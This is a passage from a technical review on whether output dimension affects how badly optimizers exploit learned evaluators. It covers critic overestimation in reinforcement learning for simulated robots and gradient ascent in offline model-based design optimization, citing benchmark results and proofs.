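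DDPG alternates between two updates. The first changes the policy, also called the actor, so that its action moves along the critic's gradient. This rule, the deterministic policy gradient, is the reward-gradient formula with an action in place of a picture.

The second update trains the critic. If action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, the software moves Q(s, a) towards the target

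y = r + γQ′(s′, π′(s′)).

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, often 0.99, and Q′ and π′ are slowly updated copies of the critic and the policy, known as target networks.

The target y depends on the action that the policy would now take in s′, which the robot may never have tried there. If the critic overrates that action, the inflated value becomes part of y. The critic then learns to overrate the action a too, and the error spreads to the states that lead to s.

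Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this procedure pushes the critic's estimates upwards. They compare two small policy updates of the same size. One follows the learned critic's gradient, and the other follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows in practice. The learned critic must rate the first policy at least as highly as the second, because the first update climbs the critic's score as steeply as possible. For the same reason, the second policy must be at least as good as the first in truth. If the critic doesn't undervalue the second policy on average, then

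critic's value of first ≥ critic's value of second ≥ true value of second ≥ true value of first.

So the critic's estimate of the value of the policy that training produces is either too high or correct. The number of action dimensions does not appear in the proof.

A small overestimate can become a large one. Suppose that each target is too high by b, on top of whatever error it copies from the next state. The total overestimate E then settles where E = b + γE, which gives

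E = b / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the total is 100 times b. An error of 0.1 grows to about 1 after 10 rounds of copying and 6.3 after 100 rounds, and it approaches 10. In Fujimoto and colleagues' general version, the critic learns the discounted sum of future rewards minus the discounted sum of its future errors. Errors of opposite sign would partly cancel, but when the policy selects overrated actions, the errors tend to be overestimates.

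This amplifier is the same for 3 motors as for 300. Output dimension can affect the total only through b, so if b grew with √n, E would too. A frozen image scorer has no such loop, so if it overrates a picture by 0.1, the error stays at 0.1. A critic could therefore end up with larger errors than an image scorer even if each of its individual errors were much smaller.

### Overestimation with a handful of motors

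Fujimoto and colleagues measured how much DDPG's critic overestimated value on Hopper, whose actions have 3 numbers, and Walker2d, a planar two-legged walker whose actions have 6. At intervals over a million training steps, they averaged the critic's estimate over 10,000 states and compared it with the average discounted reward from 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated on both tasks. They plotted the gap as curves but did not give its size as a number.

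A second experiment on Hopper helps separate the policy's contribution to the error from ordinary noise in the critic. When the researchers held the policy fixed, the critic's values settled at similar levels however fast the target networks changed. When the policy, which outputs only three numbers, was also learning from the critic, fast-changing target networks made the values diverge wildly. Most of that error must have come from the interaction between the two, as the policy learned to raise the critic's score while the critic learned from the policy's choices.

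Their remedy, an algorithm called TD3, trains two critics from different random starting points and uses the lower estimate in the target:

y = r + γ min(Q′₁, Q′₂).

An overrated action now inflates the target only if both critics overrate it. But the two learn from the same data and targets, so they share some errors. Taking the minimum can also make estimates too low, but this does less harm, because the policy avoids actions that the critic underrates and the error doesn't spread in the same way.

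The table shows how the final return, the total reward per episode, changed when the researchers removed only this remedy from TD3. Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Robot | Numbers per action | Return with TD3 | Return without the lower-of-two rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 3,305 | 1,837 | −44% |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 9,533 | 9,793 | +3% |
| Walker2d | 6 | 4,565 | 2,579 | −43% |
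| Ant | 8 | 4,185 | 850 | −80% |

These results give little sign that action length determines how much damage overestimation does. Ant has the longest action and lost the most return, but HalfCheetah lost nothing while Walker2d, whose action is the same length, lost almost half. Hopper's action is half as long as Walker2d's, and it lost as much. Returns reflect the critic's error only indirectly.

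TD3 also adds a little random noise to the action in the target, to stop the policy from settling on narrow peaks in the critic's estimate. Removing this noise cut the return by 28% on Hopper and 12% on Walker2d, but by only 1% on Ant. If the critic were linear in the action, the noise would not help, because averaging over it would leave the estimate unchanged. So at least on the smaller robots, some of the harm probably came from false peaks and not from the long, steady slopes that the linear explanation describes.

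### Critic error on larger robots

The best measurements across action sizes come from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*. They studied TD-MPC2, an algorithm that trains a policy on a critic's score but uses a planner to choose the robot's actions. On four tasks, they compared the critic's estimate with the policy's average return over 100 episodes. The Hopper used here comes from a different collection of tasks and has four motors instead of three.

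| Task | Numbers per action | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid with hands, sliding | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid with hands, running | 61 | 2,159% |

The error rises with action size more steeply than the linear explanation predicts. The dog's action is 9 times as long as Hopper's, so the gain under a per-coordinate budget should be 3 times as large under the square-root law, or 9 times as large if the average gradient entry stays the same. The overestimate is 15 times as large. The errors on the two humanoid tasks differ by a factor of almost three, even though both use the same robot and the same 61-number action. Larger robots also have more state readings and harder tasks, which may add to the error. The percentages are presumably relative to the true return, so a moderate error becomes a huge percentage when a policy earns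 almost nothing.

Lin and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the policy close to actions the planner has chosen, leaving the length of the action unchanged. The overestimate fell sharply on all four tasks, and the average return across 14 tasks for the 61-motor humanoid more than doubled. A policy that only imitated the planner, without following the critic's gradient, did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it. So a long action produces a large error only when the policy is also free to choose actions that the critic has rarely seen.

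*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) offers less direct evidence from the same algorithm, TD-MPC2, by comparing the returns of its policy and planner. On humanoid and dog running tasks, the policy had much lower returns than the planner, and the paper infers from this gap that the critic's values were inaccurate.

### Studies that measured only returns

Other comparisons across action dimensions report policy performance but not critic error. A low return is weak evidence that the policy exploited the critic, since a policy can also fail because it never finds a good action.

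This probably happened in *Q-Learning in Enormous Action Spaces via Amortized Approximate Maximization* (Van de Wiele, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2020), which covers simulated robots with up to 21 numbers per action. The researchers replaced the actor with a search that scores several hundred candidate actions and picks the best. With five settings for each of 21 motors, there are about 480 trillion possible actions. On the humanoid, searches that drew candidates by a fixed procedure largely failed. A search that learned which candidates to propose succeeded, and so did D3PG, a version of DDPG that follows the critic's gradient. If exploitation were the main problem with long actions, D3PG should have done worse than the weak searches. The researchers suggest that imperfect search might even reduce overestimation, but left that question to future work.

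Otto, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Learning for High-Dimensional Action Spaces*, removed the action from the critic. Their method, Vlearn, learns the value of each state, so the critic provides no gradient with respect to the action. They compared it with SAC, which trains its policy through a critic that scores actions, much as TD3 does. SAC was better on HalfCheetah, and the two were about level on Hopper and Walker2d. Vlearn was slightly better on Ant, which has 8 numbers per action, and had a 25% higher return on Humanoid, which has 17. On a dog model with 38 (the trotting dog above, by a slightly different count), Vlearn learned reliably and SAC was unstable. On a muscle-driven hand with 39, Vlearn had the best overall result but was not best on every task.

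That pattern fits the idea that policies exploit critics more easily when actions have many dimensions, but two other methods in the same study suggest the explanation isn't that simple. MPO also failed on the dog, although it reweights sampled actions instead of following the critic's gradient. V-trace, which Otto and colleagues ran with a critic that takes only states as input, was among the worst. Vlearn also limits how far each update can move the policy, and a version with a looser limit failed to learn on Ant.

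Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, came closer to changing only the number of action dimensions. An Ant with three joints per leg had 12, and a Swimmer with 15 segments had 14. A standard actor-critic method performed poorly on both robots, while Kobayashi's method learned stably on both. Both methods use a critic that evaluates states, so neither can exploit an action gradient. A third method, MME, trains its policy on a critic that evaluates actions. Its best runs on Ant beat all others, but its results varied widely.

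Kobayashi suggests that MME's critic easily produces wrong gradients, but did not measure them. Kobayashi gives the same explanation for MME's complete failure on LunarLander and BipedalWalker, where a noisy reward depended directly on the action. Actions in those tasks have only 2 and 4 numbers, so if wrong gradients are to blame in all these cases, they can occur even when actions are short. Extra joints also add readings to the robot's state and make its body harder to coordinate, so the enlarged robots don't isolate the effect of action size.

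A cleaner experiment would add dummy motors that have no effect on the robot. The state, the task and the best possible return would stay the same. The true gradient with respect to the added action dimensions would be zero, as it is for an invisible change to a picture, so anything the policy gained in the critic's score by changing them would be error.

### What slows exploitation in control

DDPG and TD3 keep each action number within the motors' range by ending the policy with a tanh function, which outputs values between −1 and 1. Tanh almost blocks the gradient near the ends of this range. At an action of 0.99, only 2% of the critic's gradient gets through, so the policy hardly moves that number any further, or back if the critic's estimate later changes. The range limits what a policy can gain from one decision, although a wide range can make up for having few action numbers, as the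 HalfCheetah example showed. It does not limit the error that accumulates from one target to the next.

New experience limits exploitation of the critic more strongly. When the policy moves towards an overrated action, the robot tries it and earns less than the critic predicted, and the next updates lower the critic's estimate. A frozen scorer is not corrected in this way when an image generator finds a fault in it.

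*Adaptively Calibrated Critic Estimates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dorka, Welschehold and colleagues, 2021) made this correction explicit. It started from an algorithm that has five critics each predict a range of possible returns, then drops the highest predictions before computing the target. The paper that introduced the algorithm, *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020), found that dropping some predictions was essential but dropping too many hurt performance. About once every thousand steps, Dorka and colleagues compared the critics' recent predictions with the returns that followed, and dropped more predictions if the estimates were too high.

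Averaged over six simulated robots, this gave more accurate values than any fixed setting Dorka and colleagues tried. The amount of correction differed greatly between robots and changed during training. They also found that updating the critics four times as often sped up learning on every robot, whereas the same change gave mixed results for TD3 and SAC. Frequent updates normally make errors build up faster, but critics can be updated more often when they are repeatedly checked against real returns.

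New experience helps only if it covers the actions that the critic overrates. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a small maze in which the critic overrates one of two exits. From one starting point, a planner that looks a step ahead always finds the better exit, so it never visits the overrated one and the estimate is never corrected. From another starting point, the same error leads the planner to the worse exit. A policy that followed the critic would have gone to the overrated exit at once, and the error would have been corrected. TD-MPC2 has this problem throughout training, because the planner collects the data while the policy supplies the actions for the critic's targets.

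Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset. The policy can move to actions that aren't in the dataset, and no later reward will correct the critic if it is wrong about them. This form of training most resembles training a generator on a frozen scorer. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and Lin and colleagues borrowed their penalty from this work.

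### Planning several steps ahead

A planner that looks h steps ahead chooses a sequence of actions instead of a single one. For a robot with m motors, it optimizes h × m numbers, so a three-step plan for the 61-motor humanoid has 183. TD-MPC2's planner draws many random sequences, uses a learned model to predict where each one leads, and scores it by

predicted rewards over h steps + γʰ × critic's value of the final state.

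The planner then concentrates the next round of sequences around the high-scoring ones. The robot carries out only the first action before the planner starts again.

More numbers give the planner more ways to find a false high score. But the critic now judges only what happens after the plan ends, so its errors matter less. Lin and colleagues give worst-case bounds for both situations. If the critic's value is never more than ξ away from the best achievable value, a policy that maximizes the critic directly loses at most

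2γξ / (1 − γ),

while a planner with an accurate model loses at most

2γʰξ / (1 − γʰ).

With γ = 0.99, the first bound is 198ξ and the second, for three steps, is 65ξ. The extra dimensions would have to triple the critic's error before the planner's bound became as bad as the policy's. This comparison favors the planner because it assumes a perfect model. In practice, the sequence passes through an imperfect model h times, and the planner can exploit the model's errors just as it exploits the critic's.

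TD-MPC2's planner doesn't follow a gradient, so it isn't a direct test of reward-gradient training on longer outputs. *Dream-MPC* (2026) does use gradients to improve its plans, and these were slightly better than its policy's own actions. But when the planner was used during training, it could not match random sampling on high-dimensional problems. The paper notes that gradient-based planners tend to get stuck at local optima. Here, too, the difficulty with more dimensions was that the planner found too few high-scoring plans rather than too many.

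*Dream-MPC* also reports that TD-MPC2's critic underestimated the true values, by a wide margin when training used no planner and by less when it did. Lin and colleagues found large overestimates and blamed the planner for leaving them uncorrected. Both findings may be right for their own tasks. A planner's wider exploration can raise estimates for good actions that the policy would have missed, and still not test the bad actions that the policy prefers. A critic's error on a large robot is evidently not always an overestimate, so error alone does not prove exploitation.

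### Actions in chunks

Some policies output several future actions at once, called a chunk. If each action has m numbers, a chunk of h actions has h × m numbers, and the critic scores them all together. Chunking therefore raises the output dimension n without changing the robot or the task.

In *Coarse-to-fine Q-Network with Action Sequence for Data-Efficient Robot Learning*, Seo and Abbeel (2024) trained SAC and TD3 to output action sequences on a task in which a humanoid has to stand. Both algorithms severely overestimated the value of their actions and failed completely. Seo and Abbeel attribute this to the wider action space, which leaves the critic with more errors for the actor to exploit. This is the most direct report of exploitation in longer control outputs.

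In the same paper, Seo and Abbeel used human demonstrations to train networks to predict the rewards that would follow a recorded action or sequence of actions. The predictions were more accurate for sequences of 50 actions than for single actions. Longer sequences therefore made the evaluator better on familiar examples, even though an actor producing them could exploit the evaluator more. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) reports a similar result in a different kind of reinforcement learning, where the critic became more accurate as chunks got longer but the policy performed best at a moderate length.

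Seo and Abbeel avoided the overestimation by removing the actor. Their algorithm divides the range of each number in the action into a few intervals, picks the interval with the highest value, and repeats the process inside it. It still outputs action sequences of the same length, but nothing follows the critic's gradient to an arbitrary point. This suggests that long action sequences cause overestimation mainly when an optimizer can search them freely.

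Chunks can also weaken the amplifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (2025) trains the critic on the rewards from all h steps plus the value of the state that follows. An error then passes through one target every h steps, and the total overestimate becomes

E = b / (1 − γʰ).

With chunks of five actions and γ = 0.99, the amplifier falls from 100 to about 20, while a Humanoid policy's output grows from 17 numbers to 85. If b grows with √n, it rises 2.2-fold and the total overestimate falls by about half. If b grows in proportion to n, the two effects almost cancel. Chunking should increase the total error only if b grows faster than the output does, or if the targets don't cover more steps. Seo and Abbeel's own algorithm worked best with targets that covered one or three steps. If their SAC and TD3 runs used similar targets, the longer outputs raised b without much of the offsetting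 drop in the amplifier.

As a second protection, the 2025 method keeps the policy's chunks close to those in its data, so its success is poor evidence that long outputs are safe without such a limit.

*SEAR* (2026) identifies another reason why longer chunks can lead to larger errors. Most chunk critics learn a single target value for the whole chunk, so each extra action adds dimensions but no new labels. In the least-squares model of a noisy evaluator, the ratio of dimensions to labels determined how much of a rise in score was false. *SEAR* gives the critic a separate target for each action in the chunk, which keeps the ratio the same at any chunk length.

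Chunking actions can hurt performance for reasons unrelated to exploitation. A robot that commits to several actions can't react to what happens in between, so even a perfect critic would sometimes give the best chunk a lower value than the best single action. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) therefore uses a chunked critic for stability and a single-step critic for precision. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) examines a related problem with data from policies that did react. A recorded sequence may have worked only because each action responded to events, and a critic can then overrate it as a fixed plan. The paper proves that this bias is limited if blindly repeating the recorded actions would lead to similar results. Even so, a policy that learns from such a critic can perform arbitrarily badly in the worst case. If a robot does worse with longer chunks, researchers need to measure its critic's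 error before they can attribute the loss to output dimension.

### Adversarial opponents

One well-known result in reinforcement learning seems to link dimension with vulnerability more directly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robots to beat opponents with frozen policies. The adversaries often won without playing the game well. They flailed or collapsed in ways their victims had never encountered, which made the victims fall or go off course. In sumo matches, these attacks worked much better between humanoids than between four-legged ants.

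The researchers had predicted this from work on adversarial images. The victim's observations include 24 numbers describing the adversary's position for the humanoids and 15 for the ants. When the researchers hid these numbers from the victim, the attacks mostly stopped working.

Those 24 numbers are inputs to the victim's policy. The optimizer controlled the adversary's motors and could change the victim's observations only by moving the adversary's body. The score it maximized came from the rules of the match, not from a trained evaluator, so the adversary's wins were real. The experiment therefore tests how easily a policy can be confused through its observations, but not how fast a policy exploits a critic as the number of action dimensions grows. Two sumo games are also a small sample, and a humanoid is easier to topple than an ant.

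## What design problems of different sizes show

An engineer who wants a faster robot may have thousands of past designs on file, each with a measured result, and no budget to test many new ones. Offline model-based optimization looks for a better design using those records alone. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a review of the field, describe the usual method. Researchers train a network r to predict the measured value y of each design x, then freeze it and climb its gradient g from a good existing design:

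x_{t+1} = x_t + η g(x_t).

The typical failure is exploitation, which Kim and colleagues call "objective hacking". Design problems suit the question of output dimension better than images do. The optimizer changes the design's numbers directly, with no generator in between, so the reachable dimension k equals n. The evaluator stays frozen, unlike a critic, and researchers can score the final design with the real objective, often a simulator.

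### Four continuous tasks

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) is the standard collection of test problems. In two of its tasks, the design is the body shape of a four-legged robot, Ant or D'Kitty. In Superconductor, it is the chemical formula of a material meant to superconduct at a high temperature. In Hopper Controller, it is the full set of weights of a neural network that controls the one-legged Hopper robot. Each action the network outputs has only 3 numbers, but the evaluator takes all 5,126 weights as input.

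The benchmark withholds the best designs from training for every task except Hopper Controller. Scores run from 0 for the worst design in the full dataset to 1 for the best. Plain gradient ascent starts from the 128 best training designs and takes 200 steps. The table gives the best and median true scores of the 128 results. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reduced training-set sizes, and *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives the median for Hopper Controller.

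| Task | Numbers per design (n) | Designs in dataset | Used for training (N) | Best training design | Best after ascent | Median after ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D'Kitty | 56 | 25,009 | 10,004 | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Ant | 60 | 25,009 | 10,004 | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| Superconductor | 86 | 21,263 | 17,014 | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 |

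On Ant, all 128 results were worse than the best design the optimizer started from. The steps were meant to be small enough to keep raising the predicted score, so this is a clear case of exploitation. The table doesn't give the predicted scores, so we can't tell from it how far they were from the true scores, or whether the gain on Superconductor was smaller than the network predicted.

Failure does not rise with n or n/N when measured by the best of the 128 designs. The largest task roughly matched its best training design, while Ant, with 60 numbers, did worst. But picking the best result with the real objective hides exploitation, because one design can score well even if the other 127 fail. The median is more informative. By that measure, Hopper Controller fell furthest below its best training design, by 0.91, compared with 0.43 for Ant and 0.38 for D'Kitty.

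That result fits either explanation. Hopper Controller has by far the most numbers per design and also the fewest designs, so its n/N is 1.6, while the other three lie between 0.005 and 0.006. Its 3,200 designs can differ in at most 3,199 independent directions, so at least 1,927 directions have no data. In the least-squares model of a noisy evaluator, the data no longer determine the weights in this case.

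Trabucco and colleagues multiply the step size by √n, which should have made an effect of dimension easier to see. If the gradient's 2-norm is the same at every size, each number in a design moves equally far per step however many there are, and the predicted gain grows with √n, as it does under a per-coordinate budget. A Hopper Controller design would then gain about 9 times as much predicted score per step as an Ant design.

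Hopper Controller also differs from the other tasks in ways unrelated to size. Each recorded score comes from a single simulator run, while the Ant and D'Kitty scores average 16 runs. The 128 best Hopper records therefore probably include some lucky ones that would score lower on a second run even if the optimizer changed nothing. The Hopper designs are also snapshots from 32 training runs, and good networks from different runs can have very different weights. For example, swapping two hidden units rearranges the list of weights without changing what the robot does.

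Optimization failed even when it didn't follow the evaluator's gradient. Trabucco and colleagues also ran REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method. Its best designs scored 0.266 on Ant, 0.562 on D'Kitty and −0.020 on Hopper Controller, lower than gradient ascent on all three.

### Two robots of nearly the same size

Ant and D'Kitty have almost the same dimension n and exactly the same amount of training data N, and the researchers collected both datasets in the same way. Yet after ascent, the best Ant design was 0.27 below the best training design, while the best D'Kitty design was only 0.01 below. Qian and colleagues found similar losses of 0.29 and 0.03. A factor other than dimension or data quantity must account for the difference. The medians for the two tasks are much closer, though the D'Kitty median varied widely between repetitions. The clearest difference is that a few good designs remained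 after ascent on D'Kitty but not on Ant, while the typical design got much worse on both.

The same robot can also give opposite results. *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) used an earlier version of the benchmark, with different Ant data and a controller trained for one fixed body shape. The best Ant design after gradient ascent scored 399.9 and the median scored 318.0, while the best design in the data scored 108.5. Gradient ascent also beat the best training designs on D'Kitty and Superconductor. It fell short only on Hopper Controller, where its best design scored 1,050.8 and its median 185.0, against 1,361.6 for the best in the data.

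The earlier version therefore looks like good evidence that size matters, but the later one does not, at least when judged by the best design. Ant's dimension hardly changed between them, so its change from success to failure must come mainly from the data, the controller or the details of the ascent. Hopper Controller's low median is the only failure that appears in both versions.

### A true score that is also a model

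Superconductor is the only continuous task on which plain ascent clearly succeeded in the 2022 results, and it also has the least trustworthy true score. That score is a critical temperature estimated by a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, and nobody synthesizes the proposed materials to check it. The random forest was trained on all 21,263 materials, including those withheld from the optimizer, and its ranking of unseen materials had a correlation of about 0.92 with their real ranking.

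The forest and the network learned from overlapping data, so they may share errors. A forest's prediction is an average of temperatures in its training data, so it will give an impossible formula an ordinary temperature, whereas a simulated robot with an impossible body falls over. The gain from 0.400 to 0.518 may be real, but this test is poor at detecting the kind of failure that occurred on Ant.

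### Why the DNA and molecule tasks have no fixed dimension

The other four tasks in the benchmark have discrete designs. In TF Bind 8, for example, the goal is a sequence of 8 DNA letters that binds strongly to a particular protein. Gradient ascent works by changing numbers gradually, so Trabucco and colleagues replace each letter with 4 adjustable log-probabilities, one for each possible letter, which makes 32 numbers in total. *Diversity By Design* (2025) searches the same task in a learned space of 256 numbers. Yu and colleagues compress a protein of 238 amino acids, which would otherwise take 4,760 numbers, into 32. A plot of failure against dimension would depend on these choices of representation as much as on the problem.

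Converting the result back into letters also limits exploitation. TF Bind 8 has about 65,000 possible sequences, half of them in the training data, so the optimizer can't end up far from everything the network has seen. Plain ascent raised the best score on this task from 0.439 to 0.977. On ChEMBL, a drug-design task with 1,093 molecules and 18,321 numbers in this encoding, plain ascent lowered the best score from 0.605 to 0.307. Ascent on the average of five networks gave 0.652, so much of the error was probably specific to one network.

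### Lowering false peaks

Conservative objective models train the evaluator to be pessimistic about the designs that an optimizer would find. During training, the software takes designs from the data and moves each one 50 steps up the current network's gradient. If x₀ is the original design and x_T the result, the network minimizes

½ × average (r(x₀) − y)² + α × (average r(x_T) − average r(x₀)).

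The first part fits the data. The second lowers the scores of designs that ascent reaches and raises the scores of real designs, much as adversarial training corrects a classifier on altered images. The software adjusts α so that designs found by ascent don't outscore real ones by more than a set margin, which is half a standard deviation of the measured values on continuous tasks. The final search also takes 50 steps, to keep it inside the region where the network was trained to give conservative scores.

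Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with a large enough α, the average score of the designs found this way is no higher than their average true value. That rules out overestimation on average, but the designs could still be bad. The next table shows how much the method improved on plain ascent.

| Task | n | Change in best design | Change in median design |
|---|---|---|---|
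| D'Kitty | 56 | +0.08 | +0.38 |
| Ant | 60 | +0.65 | +0.39 |
| Superconductor | 86 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Hopper Controller | 5,126 | +1.02 | +0.28 |

The advantage seems to grow with dimension when measured by the best design, but not by the median, where Hopper Controller gained less than either four-legged robot. Part of the advantage may also come from stopping sooner, since plain ascent ran for 200 steps. When Trabucco and colleagues tracked true scores step by step, plain ascent did well for a hand-picked number of steps and soon got worse, while the conservative models' scores stayed steady.

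RoMA (robust model adaptation) smooths the evaluator instead of making it pessimistic. It first trains the network to predict well when random noise is added to the designs and when its weights change slightly in the most damaging way. Then, before each gradient ascent step, it adjusts the weights a little to shrink the gradient at the current design while keeping the score there almost unchanged. This should flatten narrow false peaks, but noise alone, like the noise in TD3's targets, would not correct a long, steady slope in the wrong direction.

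In tests by Yu and colleagues, RoMA's best Hopper Controller design scored 2.3 times as high as plain ascent's. The gains were about 17% on Ant and 16% on Superconductor, and there was no gain on D'Kitty. This again suggests a larger benefit at high dimension. However, the median Hopper Controller design still scored less than half as high as the best design in the data. RoMA did not transfer well to the 2022 tasks. Qian and colleagues list its best scores as 0.430 on Ant and 0.767 on D'Kitty, both below the best training design, whereas conservative models reached 0.916 and 0.949.

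### Newer results, without the largest task

Any argument that size has an effect depends on Hopper Controller, which recent researchers have mostly stopped using. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) excludes the task because of a fault in how its scores are normalized and converted back, which it attributes to randomness in the policy. The 25-method comparison by Qian and colleagues also omits it. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) still compares its method with gradient ascent, but its only continuous tasks from the benchmark are Ant and D'Kitty. Designs in the remaining continuous tasks in these comparisons have between 56 and 86 numbers, too narrow a range to show much about the effect of dimension.

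Within that range, how the evaluator is trained makes a large difference. In *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) train the evaluator to rank good designs above bad ones instead of predicting their values, then use gradient ascent as usual. On the Ant task, which has 60 design parameters, their best design scored 0.941, against 0.273 for plain gradient ascent in the comparison by Qian and colleagues.

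Lyu and colleagues also prove a bound on ranking errors that grows with the distance between the training data and the best designs. In a test with two numbers per design, they trained evaluators on the worst 60% of designs and found that mistakes became more common farther from the data. A large n can increase that distance, but the problem clearly doesn't require a large n.

Qian and colleagues ask how accurate an evaluator has to be, and their answer does leave a role for dimension. They consider an objective with a single valley, which the optimizer tries to descend, the mirror image of climbing a single hill. If the learned gradient is never wrong by more than ζ along the optimizer's path, the average of the designs it visits in T steps is worse than the best possible design by at most

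(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD,

where G is the steepest true gradient and D is the greatest distance between two permitted designs. More steps shrink the first term but not the second. If every number in the design has a range of 1, then D = √n, so the same gradient error permits a loss that grows with √n. This is an upper limit and not a forecast, but it has the same form as the gain under a per-coordinate budget.

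They also cite a proof by Balkanski and Singer that, for some single-valley objectives, the number of examples needed to find even a roughly good design grows exponentially with n. A network can learn those objectives accurately on average from far fewer examples. Low average error on past designs therefore does not rule out exploitation in high dimensions, although these objectives are worst cases constructed for the proof.

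Experiments on synthetic functions could separate the two explanations confounded in Hopper Controller. Researchers can define such functions at any size, and calculating the true score takes almost no compute, as Kim and colleagues point out. Qian and colleagues used two of them at 5, 10, 15 and 20 dimensions, with 30,000 designs each, to compare ways of constructing search paths. Running plain gradient ascent on the same functions, extended to thousands of dimensions, would show whether failure comes sooner as the dimension n grows with the number of designs N fixed, and whether it still does when N grows in proportion to n.
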